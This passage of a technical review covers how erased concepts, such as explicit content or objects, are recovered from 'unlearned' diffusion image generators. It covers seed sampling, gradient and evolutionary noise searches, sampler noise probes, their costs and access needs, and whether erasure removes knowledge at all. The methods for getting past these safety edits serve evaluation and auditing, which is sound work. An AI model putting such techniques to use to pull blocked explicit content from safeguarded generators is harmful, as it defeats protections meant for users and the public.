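| UCE | 71 | 35.5% | 1,339 | 33.5% | 25% |
| MACE | 61 | 30.5% | 1,235 | 30.9% | 22% |
| EAP | 65 | 32.5% | 1,142 | 28.6% | 25% |
| RECELER | 39 | 19.5% | 693 | 17.3% | 12% |
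| ESD | 28 | 14.0% | 510 | 12.75% | 7% |
| ACE | 28 | 14.0% | 491 | 12.3% | 4% |
| SalUn | 4 | 2.0% | 88 | 2.2% | 1% |

Komaei Koma and colleagues warn that a model can pass a one-seed benchmark and still be unsafe with other seeds. Individual prompts can pass on one seed and fail on another, but testing more seeds barely changes the average failure rate. For ESD, the rate is slightly lower over 20 seeds than over one. Each prompt has some probability p of failing on a random seed, so testing each of 200 prompts on one random seed gives an unbiased estimate of the average p. More seeds make the estimate more precise but don't systematically raise it.

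A one-seed test misses many of the prompts that can fail. The ESD model passed on 172 prompts with the fixed seed, but at a re-emergence rate of 7%, those prompts produced about 241 of its 510 failures, or nearly half. The other 269 came from the 28 prompts that had failed with the fixed seed, and amount to 48% of those prompts' images. This breakdown assumes that the re-emergence rate was calculated from the same 4,000 images. The fixed-seed result is still informative, since prompts that failed once were about seven times as likely to fail again.

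FMN has the highest re-emergence rate, at 55%, but this mostly reflects weak erasure. The model failed on 152 of 200 prompts with one seed, so that test was enough to show it was unsafe. EAP and UCE illustrate the problem better, because a quarter of the images from their apparently safe prompts showed the concept.

SalUn had the fewest failures but damaged the model most. Its CLIP score on harmless versions of the prompts, such as "a person", was 0.200, compared with 0.247 for the original model and at least 0.221 for every other method in the table. Its FID, which measures how far generated images are from real photographs in a classifier's feature space, rose from 17.8 to 23.0, while no other method exceeded 18.9. SalUn's low failure count may therefore be partly due to the model becoming worse at following prompts in general.

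### When the fixed seed is misleading

Komaei Koma and colleagues repeated the comparison on one-step models in *Unlearning at the Starting Line*, where the two averages sometimes differed. On SDXL-Turbo, a larger relative of SD-Turbo, RECELER failed on 39.5% of prompts with the fixed seed but on only 15.9% of images over 20 seeds. With 200 independent draws, the standard error would be about 2.6 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap. The other four methods also had higher failure rates with the fixed seed.

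One possible explanation is that all the prompts shared a seed, and therefore the same starting noise. If that noise made the concept more likely to appear, it could raise the chance of failure for many prompts at once. Giving each prompt its own seed would avoid this without extra computation.

One-seed counts are also too imprecise for comparing similar models. On SD-Turbo, retraining AGE on difficult noise reduced its failures from 374 to 308 over 20 seeds. With the fixed seed, failures rose from 13 to 15, a difference that could easily be chance.

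### The choice of detector and the results on newer models

The detector affects the measured rate far more than the number of seeds does. For the ESD version of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the NudeNet detector flagged 5.3% of the images made with 20 seeds, while OpenNSFW2 flagged 12.75%. Human annotators, who saw images from only 100 of the prompts, marked 24% of those images as explicit. Prompt selection alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large. On SD-Turbo, by contrast, annotators and OpenNSFW2 agreed to within 1.3 percentage points.

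NudeNet and the annotators ranked the models erased with UCE, ESD, ACE, EAP and RECELER in the same order. OpenNSFW2 swapped only ESD and ACE, which were almost tied. Comparisons between methods are therefore more reliable than any single failure rate.

Komaei Koma and colleagues also tested newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO) and EraseAnything are erasure methods suited to their transformer-based designs.

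| Generator | Erasure method | Failure rate, one seed | Failure rate, 20 seeds | Original model, 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | ESD | 16.0% | 16.8% | 58.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | EAP | 37.5% | 35.3% | 58.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | DUO | 30.0% | 31.1% | – |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | EraseAnything | 24.0% | 25.1% | 38.9% |

Again, the average hardly depends on the number of seeds. EraseAnything removed only about a third of the original FLUX model's failures, whereas ESD removed 85% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Both the methods and the generators differ, so this doesn't show that newer designs are harder to edit. The paper gives no re-emergence rates for these models.

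### The arithmetic of repeated draws

For a single prompt with failure probability p, the chance that N independent seeds all pass is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

$$P_N = 1-(1-p)^N$$

With p = 7% and N = 20, the formula gives about 77%. This is an upper bound on the share of the 172 prompts ESD had passed that would fail at least once in 20 more tries, because the 7% is an average over prompts.

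Suppose that 10% of the prompts fail on 70% of seeds and the rest never fail. The average is still 7%, but at most 10% of the prompts can ever fail. Most of the failures are repeats on prompts that have already failed, so they don't add to the number of vulnerable prompts. P_N is a concave function of p, which rises steeply at first and then flattens. By Jensen's inequality, the average of P_N across prompts is never more than P_N evaluated at the average p. The two are equal only if every prompt has the same p.

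ESD's results show that p varies widely between prompts. If every prompt had the same p, the re-emergence rate would equal the overall rate of 12.75%, but it is 7%. If p follows a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1, these two rates imply a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points between prompts. About a third of the apparently safe prompts would then fail at least once in 20 tries, instead of 77%.

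The true share could differ, since many distributions fit the same two numbers. The 241 failures could have come from as few as 13 prompts. Counting the prompts with at least one failure would resolve this without generating new images.

By the same formula, a clean result proves little, since a prompt with a 14% failure probability still has about a 5% chance of passing 20 seeds in a row. Ruling out a failure probability above 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 clean images. Komaei Koma and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe their results as evidence about sampled noise, not a guarantee for the worst case.

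Tests on objects come closer to the case of a single p. For each erased object, Komaei Koma and colleagues generated 500 images with different seeds, and a ResNet-50 classifier looked for the object. If all 500 images used the same prompt, as in the team's later tests, the formula applies directly:

| Erased model and object | Rate per image | Chance of at least one hit in 20 seeds | Seeds needed for a 95% chance |
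|---|---|---|---|
| UCE, garbage truck | 14.8% | 96% | 19 |
| ACE, golf ball | 8.0% | 81% | 36 |
| ESD, church | 2.6% | 41% | 114 |
| ESD, parachute | 0.4% | 8% | 748 |

The parachute rate comes from two images out of 500, so two classifier mistakes could account for all of it. The true rate could also be several times higher. For objects erased this well, a person should check the few images the classifier flags.

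### Using earlier images to guide the search

Random seed search learns nothing from its failures. A guided search uses the scores of earlier images to decide which noise to try next. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, describe a simple version, called zero-order search, which they used to improve ordinary image generation:

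1. Draw a random starting noise.
2. Make several variations, each at a fixed distance from it.
3. Generate an image from each variation and score it.
4. Continue from the variation with the best score, and repeat.

For a model with an erased concept, the score would measure how strongly the image shows that concept. The tester has to set the noise array directly, because consecutive seeds such as 41 and 42 produce unrelated arrays.

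Guided search can beat random search only if noises near a promising one also tend to be promising. Komaei Koma and colleagues argue that erased concepts survive in particular regions of the noise space. They support this with a t-SNE map of 4,000 starting noises, coloured by a classifier's confidence, on which the concept appears as a few peaks.

The map is weak evidence for this. In 16,384 dimensions, the distance between two random draws is almost always within a few units of 181, so every noise is about equally far from every other. t-SNE therefore has hardly any neighbourhoods to preserve, and smoothing the colours between points can create peaks by itself. A better test would be to change a successful noise slightly and check how often the concept still appears. The ReNO experiments on SD-Turbo give some indirect support, because rotating the noise by about 13 degrees was enough to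 raise the detector's scores.

Scores can also be misleading in a search without gradients. Ma and colleagues found that picking the best of many random draws quickly exploited the scorer's biases. When they used classifiers to select images of a named category, the images became easier to recognize but much less varied. They call this "verifier hacking", another name for reward hacking, and suggest that small local steps reduce it.

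### Evolutionary search

EvoSeed, presented in *Breaking Free* (Kotyan, Mao and colleagues, 2024), uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for starting noise that fools image classifiers, not to recover erased concepts. For example, when the generator is prompted for a volcano, EvoSeed looks for noise that still produces a picture of a volcano, but one that the classifier mislabels.

The algorithm, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), keeps a bell-shaped distribution over possible changes to the noise. In each generation, it draws a batch of changes and scores the resulting images. It shifts the centre of the distribution towards the changes that scored best and stretches it along directions that improved the score. EvoSeed runs for up to 100 generations and stops as soon as the classifier mislabels an image. It also limits how far each number in the noise can change.

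On small images, EvoSeed fooled the target classifier in at least 94% of 10,000 trials when each number in the starting noise could change by up to 0.3. With a limit of 0.1, it succeeded in 68% to 86%, depending on the generator and classifier. The images fooled other classifiers much less often. Those found using an ordinary classifier fooled each of three others 15% to 23% of the time.

An erasure test that searches for parachutes could accidentally find the kind of classifier errors that EvoSeed looks for deliberately. These errors transfer poorly between classifiers, which suggests that checking the result with a different classifier would catch many of them.

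To recover an erased concept, a tester could reverse EvoSeed's goal and raise the classifier's confidence instead of lowering it. Two practical problems would remain:

- **The search is very large.** The algorithm's usual rule gives a batch of 33 for Stable Diffusion 1.4's 16,384 numbers, so 100 generations would take up to 3,300 images. The full description of the distribution's shape has about 134 million separate entries, far more than 3,300 scores can determine. Most of the benefit would therefore have to come from moving the centre. Kotyan and colleagues report that the method remains practical up to about 36,864 numbers.
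- **The noise may stop being ordinary.** If every number moved by 0.3 in a direction unrelated to the original noise, the length of the array would grow from 128 to about 134, far outside the usual range. Rescaling each candidate would correct the length, though not any pattern that the search had added.

Since EvoSeed, *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025) has used evolutionary search over the noise to make images score better on a chosen objective. No published work appears to use evolutionary search to find starting noise that recovers a concept from an erased model.

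### Adding noise during sampling

Lu and colleagues tested erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a noise-based probe, which adds random noise at every denoising step. It modifies the DDIM step as follows, where x̂₀ is the current guess at the finished latent and ε is fresh Gaussian noise:

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0+\sqrt{\left|1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\eta\sigma_t^2\right|}\;\hat\epsilon+\eta\,\sigma_t\,\epsilon$$

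An ordinary random sampler adds fresh noise of size σ_t, and η scales that amount. (This η is unrelated to the erasure strength in ESD.) Setting η to 0 gives deterministic DDIM, and setting it to 1 gives the ordinary random sampler. Above 1, the latent becomes noisier than the denoiser was trained on at that step. If the predicted noise behaves like ordinary noise, the extra variance is η(η − 1)σ_t², or about 1.57σ_t² at η = 1.85.

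For each prompt, Lu and colleagues generated 24 images by combining six values of η from 1.0 to 1.85 with four slightly different scalings of the added noise. They used CLIP to select the image closest to the erased concept, then checked that image with a separate classifier. As a benchmark, the last column of the table gives the calculated chance of at least one hit in 24 independent images if every prompt had the failure rate measured without the probe.

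| Erasure method | Ordinary prompts, no probe | Noise-based probe | At least one hit in 24 images at the ordinary rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 30.7% | 59% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 27.7% | 21% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 21.9% | 66% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 13.0% | 62% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 11.0% | 41% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 2.7% | 13% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0% |

Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

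The probe recovered concepts much more often than ordinary prompts did, but it also had 24 attempts per prompt. For ESD-x, 24 ordinary images could include the erased concept for up to 59% of prompts, compared with 30.7% for the probe. The 59% is an upper bound because prompts differ and CLIP won't always choose the right image. Even so, the extra noise may have contributed little for most of these methods. Generating 24 images per prompt with the unmodified sampler and using CLIP to choose among them would show how much the noise contributed.

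ESD-u provides the strongest evidence that the extra noise helps, because its 27.7% rate exceeds the benchmark. But its ordinary rate of 1.0% has a reported standard deviation of 0.7 points. If the true rate were 1.7%, the benchmark would rise to 34%, and repeated draws alone could explain the result.

Lu and colleagues also compared the probe with ordinary random samplers. With η = 1, the classifier found the concept in 20.6% of images from ESD-x, 18.3% from UCE and 13.8% from ESD-u. The ESD-x and UCE rates are closer to the probe's than to those from ordinary prompts, and the ESD-u rate is about halfway between. It is unclear whether this comparison also kept the best of several images. If it used one image per prompt, switching from a deterministic to a random sampler is enough to bring back many erased concepts, and a test with only one sampler would miss this.

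To explain the probe, Lu and colleagues sketch a proof that added noise gives the erased model a nonzero chance of generating the concept. The proof assumes that the model retains some trace of the concept and that deterministic sampling never reaches it. Tests of erasure are largely meant to find out whether the first assumption is true, and the ordinary failure rates above zero are evidence against the second. The chance could also be far too small to matter in practice.

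Like Direct Noise Optimization, the probe changes the noise at every step, so recovering a parachute doesn't show that the starting noise alone could produce one. Rerunning the sampler from the same starting noise with η = 0 would test this directly. With η = 1, an ordinary user of a random sampler could get the same picture, but values of η above 1 produce noisier latents than the standard sampler.

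## Access, cost and success rates compared

A tester who can use a generator only through a web form can't run a test that needs the model's weights. The table compares the access each approach needs and the resources one search uses. The last column gives the best published result on a model from which explicit content or an object was erased. "Sets the noise array" means the tester chooses all 16,384 numbers in the starting noise instead of giving a seed.

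| Approach | Erased model's weights | Original model | Scorer | Reference image | Sets the noise array | Time | Memory | Best result on an erased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of a finished-image score | Yes | No | Yes, with gradients | No | Yes | 20–30 s for one-step models, 3–5 min for 50 steps | 15–21 GB | Explicit content, ESD on SD-Turbo: mean detector score rose from 0.09 to 0.61 |
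| Gradient on matched predictions (IVO) | Yes | Yes, or a substitute | Only to check the image | Usually | Yes | Not reported | About 15 GB | Parachute, ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4: 100% of prompts |
| Estimated gradient | No | No | Yes, scores only | No | Yes | About 2 hours (estimate) | As for ordinary generation | None known |
| Evolutionary search | No | No | Yes, scores only | No | Yes | Up to 2 hours (estimate) | As for ordinary generation | None known |
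| Random seeds | No | No | Yes, or a person | No | No | 2.2 s per image | As for ordinary generation | Explicit content, FMN on Stable Diffusion 1.4: 81% of images |

The two-hour estimates assume that ZeNO, the estimated-gradient method of Kim and colleagues, generates 3,200 images and that EvoSeed generates up to 3,300. They also assume 2.2 seconds per image, based on *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, in which Komaei Koma and colleagues took 44.4 seconds to generate and score 20 images on an A100 GPU. A batch of 40 took 171.8 seconds, almost twice as long per image, so the estimates assume smaller batches.

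### Why the success rates are not a ranking

The results in the last column measure different things. The first is an average detector score, the IVO result is a share of prompts, and the random-seed result is a share of single images. IVO can also make several attempts per prompt. The generators, concepts and detectors differ too.

The choice of prompts may affect success rates as much as the search does. For explicit content, Li and colleagues generated ten images per prompt with the original model and kept only the prompts for which all ten showed the content. They chose prompts for objects and styles in a similar way. On the explicit-content prompts in the random-seed study, the original model showed the content in 85% of images. Almost any search would probably do better on Li and colleagues' more strictly selected prompts. FMN's 81% is close to the original model's 85%, so it mostly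 reflects weak erasure.

The most direct comparison between two approaches is for parachutes erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD. IVO recovered them on every prompt, while random seeds recovered them in 0.4% of images. However, Zhang and colleagues, using their own ESD model, found parachutes on 4% of ordinary prompts (two of 50) with no attack. That sample is small, but a tenfold difference in the random rate would greatly change how much the gradient search appears to add.

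### Reconciling the reported costs

Two papers give very different run times for ReNO. Eyring and colleagues report 20 to 50 seconds per image, depending on the generator. In *Unlearning at the Starting Line*, Komaei Koma and colleagues report an average of 0.55 seconds and about 20 GB of memory, but they don't say whether the time covers one gradient step or a whole search.

The 0.55-second figure is almost certainly the time for one step. Both teams used A100 GPUs, and Eyring and colleagues measured 0.4 seconds per step on SD-Turbo and 0.6 on SDXL-Turbo, using 15 and 21 GB of memory respectively. If 0.55 seconds covered a 50-step search, each step would take 0.011 seconds, about 36 times faster than their SD-Turbo measurement. At 0.55 seconds per step, the search takes 27.5 seconds, which agrees with their results.

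Scoring accounts for much of this time. With CLIP as the only scorer, Eyring and colleagues needed 0.2 seconds per step and 10 GB on SD-Turbo. Adding three preference models doubled the time and raised the memory to 15 GB. A search guided by one small parachute classifier might therefore need less compute than the table suggests. Larger generators need more memory, and the 12-billion-parameter FLUX-schnell needed 50 GB even at half precision.

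The same paper gives two running times for DOODL, which optimizes noise through a 50-step sampler. Its overview of earlier methods lists 10 minutes per image, but in its direct comparison with ReNO, DOODL took 24 seconds per step and 20 minutes in total. At 20 minutes each, searches from the 1,000 starting noises in the SD-Turbo erasure test would take about two weeks instead of one.

Tang and colleagues reached high scores in three to five minutes with Direct Noise Optimization, also using 50 denoising steps. Their search is faster because it adjusts the noise added at every step as well as the starting noise, so a test restricted to the starting noise may take longer.

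IVO uses 15 GB with Stable Diffusion 1.4 at full precision. The erased model and the original each have a denoiser with about 860 million weights, which together take up nearly 7 GB. Li and colleagues report iterations instead of run time. If IVO generates an image after each iteration to check for success, at 2.2 seconds per image, an average search for explicit content would spend about 13 seconds generating images when it starts from a picture of the concept and 32 seconds when it starts from random noise. Computing the gradients would add to this, and Li and colleagues used V100 GPUs, which are older and slower than the A100.

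### When a gradient search is worth its cost

The following example is illustrative. Suppose a tester takes 50 gradient steps through a 50-step sampler, using checkpointing to save memory. If generating one ordinary image counts as one unit of work, each gradient step costs about four units:

- one for generating the image
- one for repeating the denoiser calls during the backward pass
- two for calculating the gradients

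The whole search therefore costs about as much as 200 ordinary images. If each random image has a 1.5% chance of showing a parachute, 200 independent draws will find at least one with probability

$$1-(1-0.015)^{200} \approx 95\%$$

A gradient search would have to succeed from more than 95% of its starting noises to do better with the same computing time.

The estimate of 200 images is somewhat high because a noise search doesn't change the model's weights, so software can skip computing their gradients. Skipping them roughly halves the work in the last part and brings the total closer to 150.

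More generally, let q be the gradient search's chance of success from one starting noise, K the number of gradient steps and c the cost of each step in ordinary images. The gradient search does better when the chance p that a random image shows the concept is below

$$p^* = 1-(1-q)^{1/(cK)}$$

This follows from setting q equal to the chance of at least one success in cK random draws and solving for p. With cK = 200, the break-even rate is 1.5% for a gradient search with a 95% success rate, 0.35% for one with a 50% rate, and 0.11% for one with a 20% rate.

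Random draws have a further advantage because the tester can stop at the first success. At p = 1.5%, that takes 67 images on average. A gradient search can also stop early, as IVO seems to do, but each step still takes as much compute as generating several images.

The random rates for harmless objects fall on both sides of this threshold. Komaei Koma and colleagues erased ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. After ESD, chain saws, churches, gas pumps and golf balls still appeared in 1.8% to 2.6% of images. For each of these, a set of 200 random images would include the object at least 97% of the time, so a gradient search could improve little on random sampling. Parachutes, at 0.4%, would appear at least once in 55% of such sets. Cassette players, English springers and tench never appeared in 500 images each.

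EAP is a better subject for gradient searches. Nine of its ten erased objects never appeared, and the classifier found the tenth, churches, in 0.2% of images, or one in 500. A gradient search that worked even occasionally on these models could find erased objects that a few hundred random images would miss.

Testers can estimate p by generating images from random seeds. If 200 images contain no parachute, p is probably below 1.5%, and a gradient search becomes more worthwhile. Trying random seeds first takes at most as much compute as the gradient search, and it provides the baseline that the ReNO and IVO experiments lack.

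**Measured searches on an ordinary generator** show a similar trade-off. Tang and colleagues needed about 2 seconds to generate an image with Stable Diffusion 1.5, so their ten minutes of random sampling would cover about 300 images. If aesthetic scores for a given prompt follow a bell curve, the improvement over that time, from 5.37 to 6.53, implies the following results for shorter random searches:

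| Time | Best random image (estimated) | Noise optimization (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6.2 | 5.75 |
| 3 minutes | 6.4 | 7.20 |

Random sampling would score higher than noise optimization after one minute but lower after three. Each gradient step takes roughly 8 seconds by the earlier estimate, so the first minute allows only seven or eight. Reducing the sampler from 50 denoising steps to 20 raised the one-minute optimized score to 6.77, probably because more gradient steps fit into the time. A tester could also search an erased model with the shorter sampler, but would then have to check the resulting noise with the usual 50 denoising steps.

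A gradient search for an erased object may take longer to outperform random sampling, because its first images may contain no trace of the object.

The same accounting gives a rough comparison between IVO and random seeds on parachutes. An iteration should take at most about as much compute as generating five images, allowing four for a gradient through the full sampler and one to check the result. Fifteen iterations, slightly more than the explicit-content average from random noise, would then take as much compute as about 75 images. Random seeds need 74 images for a 95% chance of success if the success rate is 4%, or 748 if it is 0.4%. IVO would need about the same compute as random seeds in the first case and about a tenth as much in the second. Its parachute searches may have needed a different number of iterations, and they usually started from a picture of a parachute, which random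 seeds don't require.

### Seeds, noise arrays and deployed systems

Every approach in the table except random seeds needs direct control of the noise array. The open-source library Diffusers allows this, since its Stable Diffusion pipeline accepts either a seeded random number generator or a complete array through its "latents" argument. Hosted services generally give users less control. Stability AI and Midjourney have both offered a seed setting, but a seed only selects one of the arrays that the service's generator can produce.

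An optimized array almost never has a corresponding seed. A 32-bit seed can take about 4.3 billion values, so it can select at most that many arrays. To see how close the nearest of them is likely to be, suppose N random arrays each contain D numbers. The greatest cosine similarity between any of them and a particular target is typically about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{D}}$$

For N = 2³² and D = 16,384, this is 0.052, which corresponds to an angle of 87 degrees. With 64-bit seeds, the angle would still be about 86 degrees. ReNO's optimized noise on SD-Turbo was about 13 degrees from its starting point. If a seed produced that starting point, no other seed is likely to come nearly as close to the optimized noise, but reusing that seed only reproduces the image from before the search. The chance that a new random array lies within 13 degrees of the optimized noise is less than 1 in 10^10,000.

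Other seeds may produce the concept, because a successful noise doesn't have to resemble the optimized one. If one random image in a million showed a parachute, about 4,300 of the 32-bit seeds would work for that prompt. Finding one would take a million images on average, or about 25 days at 2.2 seconds each. Optimization can therefore show that a concept is recoverable long before a seed search would.

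Researchers need to publish the optimized noise array for others to reproduce their result. For random draws, a seed may be enough, but they should also report the software and hardware, because the same seed can produce different arrays on a CPU and a GPU.

Some services also accept an image alongside the prompt, which gives users indirect influence over the starting latent. Li and colleagues used this route with IVO's optimized noises to attack three generators that had not undergone concept erasure. The attack succeeded on 48% of prompts with Stable Diffusion XL, 60% with Stable Diffusion 3 and 76% with Flux. The last two rates, from the May version of the paper, are lower than those in the January version. Ring-A-Bell, a prompt attack that doesn't need the target model's weights, reached 52%, 58% and 96% on the same models, so the image route offered no clear advantage over changing the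 prompt.

### Who can run each test

A user with only a prompt box can repeat a request and count how often the concept appears. If the user can also set the seed, each image can be reproduced, so an outside auditor can report which seeds produced the concept. On a hosted service, however, filters may block prompts or images. The auditor is then testing the whole service, and even if the concept rarely appears, that doesn't show that the erasure itself worked.

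To use estimated gradients or evolutionary search, a tester must be able to set the noise array but doesn't need the model's weights. This combination is unusual, because people who can set the array usually run the model themselves and could calculate exact gradients instead. The gradient-free methods are still useful when a generator is too large to backpropagate through on the available GPU, or when its software doesn't support gradients. A company could also let auditors use these methods by accepting noise arrays from them while keeping its weights private.

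People who download an erased model can run the finished-image search with any differentiable parachute classifier. IVO normally needs the original model as well as the erased one. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 weights are public, so anyone who wants a picture of a parachute can use those instead. In this case, IVO is useful for testing erasure methods but gives users no new ability.

If a company publishes only the erased weights, outsiders have to run IVO with a substitute for the original model, which may not work as well. They can still optimize a score on the finished image or retrain the model. Li and colleagues cite a study in which erased content returned after fine-tuning on unrelated concepts. An erased model is therefore not safe to publish just because it resists noise searches.

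## Control evidence: what a recovered image shows about the model

When a search finds starting noise from which an erased model draws a parachute, it proves that the model can turn some array of numbers into a picture of a parachute. Researchers usually want to know whether the erased weights still hold what the original model learned about parachutes. There are three competing explanations of a success:

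- Intact knowledge: erasure cut the link between the word and what the model knows, and the search got around the cut. Li and colleagues take this view and call the remaining knowledge "dormant memories".
- Avoidance or removal: Lu and colleagues argue that some methods steer the model away from a concept it could still draw, while others make the concept unlikely whatever the input.
- Assembly: the model contributed only general skill at drawing fabric, cords and sky. The information about what a parachute looks like came from the classifier, the reference picture or the original model.

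### From occasional successes to intact knowledge

Li and colleagues treat image generation as a mapping from a word to visual knowledge, such as contours, textures and layouts. Erasure can either destroy the knowledge or break the paths that lead to it. Erased models still show the concept in some of their images. Explicit content appeared in 74.0% of images for FMN and 12.5% for STEREO. Li and colleagues reason that a model without the knowledge could never produce the complete concept, so they conclude that the knowledge is intact and that erasure broke only some of the paths.

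Occasional successes rule out total destruction of the knowledge, but not partial loss. Suppose the prompt reaches the knowledge with probability a, and what remains is then good enough to draw the concept with probability b. A success rate of 12.5% fits a = 0.125 and b = 1, the case Li and colleagues describe. It fits a = 1 and b = 0.125 equally well, and also a = b ≈ 0.35.

A detector's yes-or-no answer may not reveal that a recovered image is missing much of the concept. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) brought concepts back by adding fixed directions to an erased model's internal activations. The detector counted some of the resulting images as recoveries even though they contained only textures or parts associated with the concept.

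Li and colleagues also found that the concept tends to appear less often in models whose noise predictions are further from the original model's. They measured this distance as 0.07 for FMN and 5.26 for STEREO. This pattern is consistent with all three explanations, because a model that had truly lost the concept would also make different predictions. IVO recovered explicit content from SalUn on only 16% of prompts, and Li and colleagues acknowledged that SalUn might have eroded some knowledge or broken every path to it.

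For ESD, there is a better argument that the knowledge survives. With the concept prompt, an ideally trained ESD model predicts u − η(p − u), and without a prompt it predicts u. The difference between these two predictions reveals the original model's guidance towards the concept:

$$p-u = -\frac{1}{\eta}\Big(\big[u-\eta(p-u)\big]-u\Big)$$

An ideal ESD model must therefore still compute the direction of a parachute to move away from it. Real ESD models only approximate the target, and mainly on the kinds of latents used in training. The argument also doesn't extend to methods that match "parachute" to a neutral phrase such as "a photo", because the two predictions then contain no trace of p. The algebra no longer guarantees that the knowledge survives, though it could remain in layers that the edit didn't change.

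### Avoidance and removal

Lu and colleagues tested the distinction between avoidance and removal by giving erased models different kinds of help to produce the erased concept. In textual inversion, an optimizer learns a new word embedding from pictures of the concept. In diffusion completion, the erased model finishes an image that the original model started. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier found the right concept, averaged over ten objects and three painting styles.

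| Erasure method | Textual inversion | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Unrelated concepts, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 65.9% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 58.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 31.8% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 6.3% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 6.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
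| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

The gap between ESD-u and STEREO is large on both tests, which supports the idea that methods differ in kind. The last three methods also damaged unrelated concepts most, so part of their resistance could come from generating worse images overall. This can't be the main reason, because gradient ascent's accuracy on unrelated concepts is about 30% lower than UCE's, while its textual inversion rate is more than 99% lower.

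Lu and colleagues say that the division isn't absolute, and STEREO's results illustrate this. Its completion rate rises from 3.2% to 21.2% when the original model runs five more steps. IVO also had mixed results on STEREO, recovering explicit content on 86% of prompts and Van Gogh's style on 62%, but tench on only 12%.

The substitutes that erased models produce are weaker evidence. If a method makes parachutes unlikely but leaves the guidance towards them in place, the model should produce a related concept that is still likely. As expected, gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to produce one consistent substitute, while the ESD variants produced more varied images. But an avoidance method such as AGE, which chooses a closely related concept as its target, can also produce a consistent substitute.

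In another test, Lu and colleagues masked part of a picture of the concept and had each erased model fill the gap. The classifier recognized the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of the results for every erasure method, including gradient ascent. But the classifier saw the whole picture, including the part the model hadn't drawn, so a model with no knowledge of the concept might have scored almost as well.

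Textual inversion has a similar weakness as evidence about erasure. It was designed to make generators draw specific new things from a few pictures, so recovering a church this way doesn't prove that the model had retained the concept.

### Information from the classifier

DOODL's experiment on rare classes directly tests how much a classifier can add. Wallace and colleagues used gradients from classifiers of bird species, dog breeds and aircraft models to optimize Stable Diffusion's starting noise. Most of the classes were rare or missing in Stable Diffusion's training data. Wallace and colleagues compared the generated images with real photographs of each class using FID, where lower is better. Noise optimization lowered FID by 3.2% for birds, 5.3% for dogs and 0.4% for aircraft, while one-step guidance with the same classifiers raised it in all three cases.

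These results support assembly only weakly, because the improvements are small and rest on four seeds, and FID doesn't measure how many images contained the right species. "Rare or missing" also groups species with few training images together with species that had none. If the training data included a few pictures of a bird, the search may have recovered something the model had already learned.

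Wallace and colleagues suggest that aircraft improved least because aircraft types differ in subtle structure and have few distinctive textures. If so, a classifier could more easily supply a painter's brushwork than the shape of an unfamiliar aircraft, and a recovered style would be weaker evidence about the erased model than a recovered object.

The same paper shows more clearly that information can enter from outside the model. The prompt mentioned only "a dog", and the search raised the CLIP similarity between the generated image and a photograph of one particular dog. Three people judged each of 96 images per method. A majority accepted the result as the same dog in the right setting for 14% of DOODL's images, compared with 2% before optimization and 1% with one-step guidance. When the dog only had to look similar, the figures were 52%, 6% and 25%.

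The looser criterion is closer to an erasure test, which accepts any image of a parachute. Stable Diffusion could already generate dogs, so the search only had to combine features the model could already produce. If an erased model can still generate hot-air balloons, tents and ropes, a search might similarly combine their features into a parachute.

### Information from a reference picture

Li and colleagues checked whether IVO simply copies the reference picture it starts from by measuring how similar its images were to that picture. Images that the original model made from the inverted noise had an average similarity above their threshold of 0.5, while IVO's images were only marginally similar. The researchers conclude that IVO's images resemble the reference only in the erased concept.

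This rules out copying the whole picture, but it doesn't show where the concept came from. If the reference supplied the parachute and the prompt supplied everything else, the images would resemble the reference in the same way.

Li and colleagues' ablations also suggest that the inverted picture contributes a good deal to IVO's success. IVO's direction term compares the two models without any prompt, using the inverted picture for the original model. This term alone succeeded on 42% of prompts. The matching term alone succeeded on 52%, and the two together on 60%. In a separate test, IVO succeeded on 98% of prompts that named the concept and 86% of those that didn't. Most successes therefore didn't depend on the broken link between the concept's name and the model's knowledge of it, although the prompts without the name may have implied the concept in other ways.

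The reference isn't essential, since IVO still recovered explicit content on 68% of prompts when it started from random noise. But the search still used the predictions of the original model as its target, and that model can generate the concept.

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* uses inversion alone and asks whether the recovered noise is plausible. Its authors, Rusanovsky and colleagues, inverted pictures of six erased concepts through models edited with nine methods. They also inverted everyday photographs through the same models. For each set, they measured how far the log densities of the recovered noises were from those of random noise, and took the ratio:

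$$d = \frac{\text{distance from random noise, erased concept}}{\text{distance from random noise, everyday photographs}}$$

A successful erasure should give a high ratio, because only very unusual noise would still produce the concept. The highest ratio was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, and many erased models had ratios similar to the original model's. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* concludes that information about the erased concepts persists in the models.

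The ratio shows that these models handle pictures of the erased concept much like other pictures, but the recovered noise can still be unusual. In one example, the two sets had average negative log densities of about 24,400 and 24,900, so even the closer set was about 12 standard deviations from the average for random noise.

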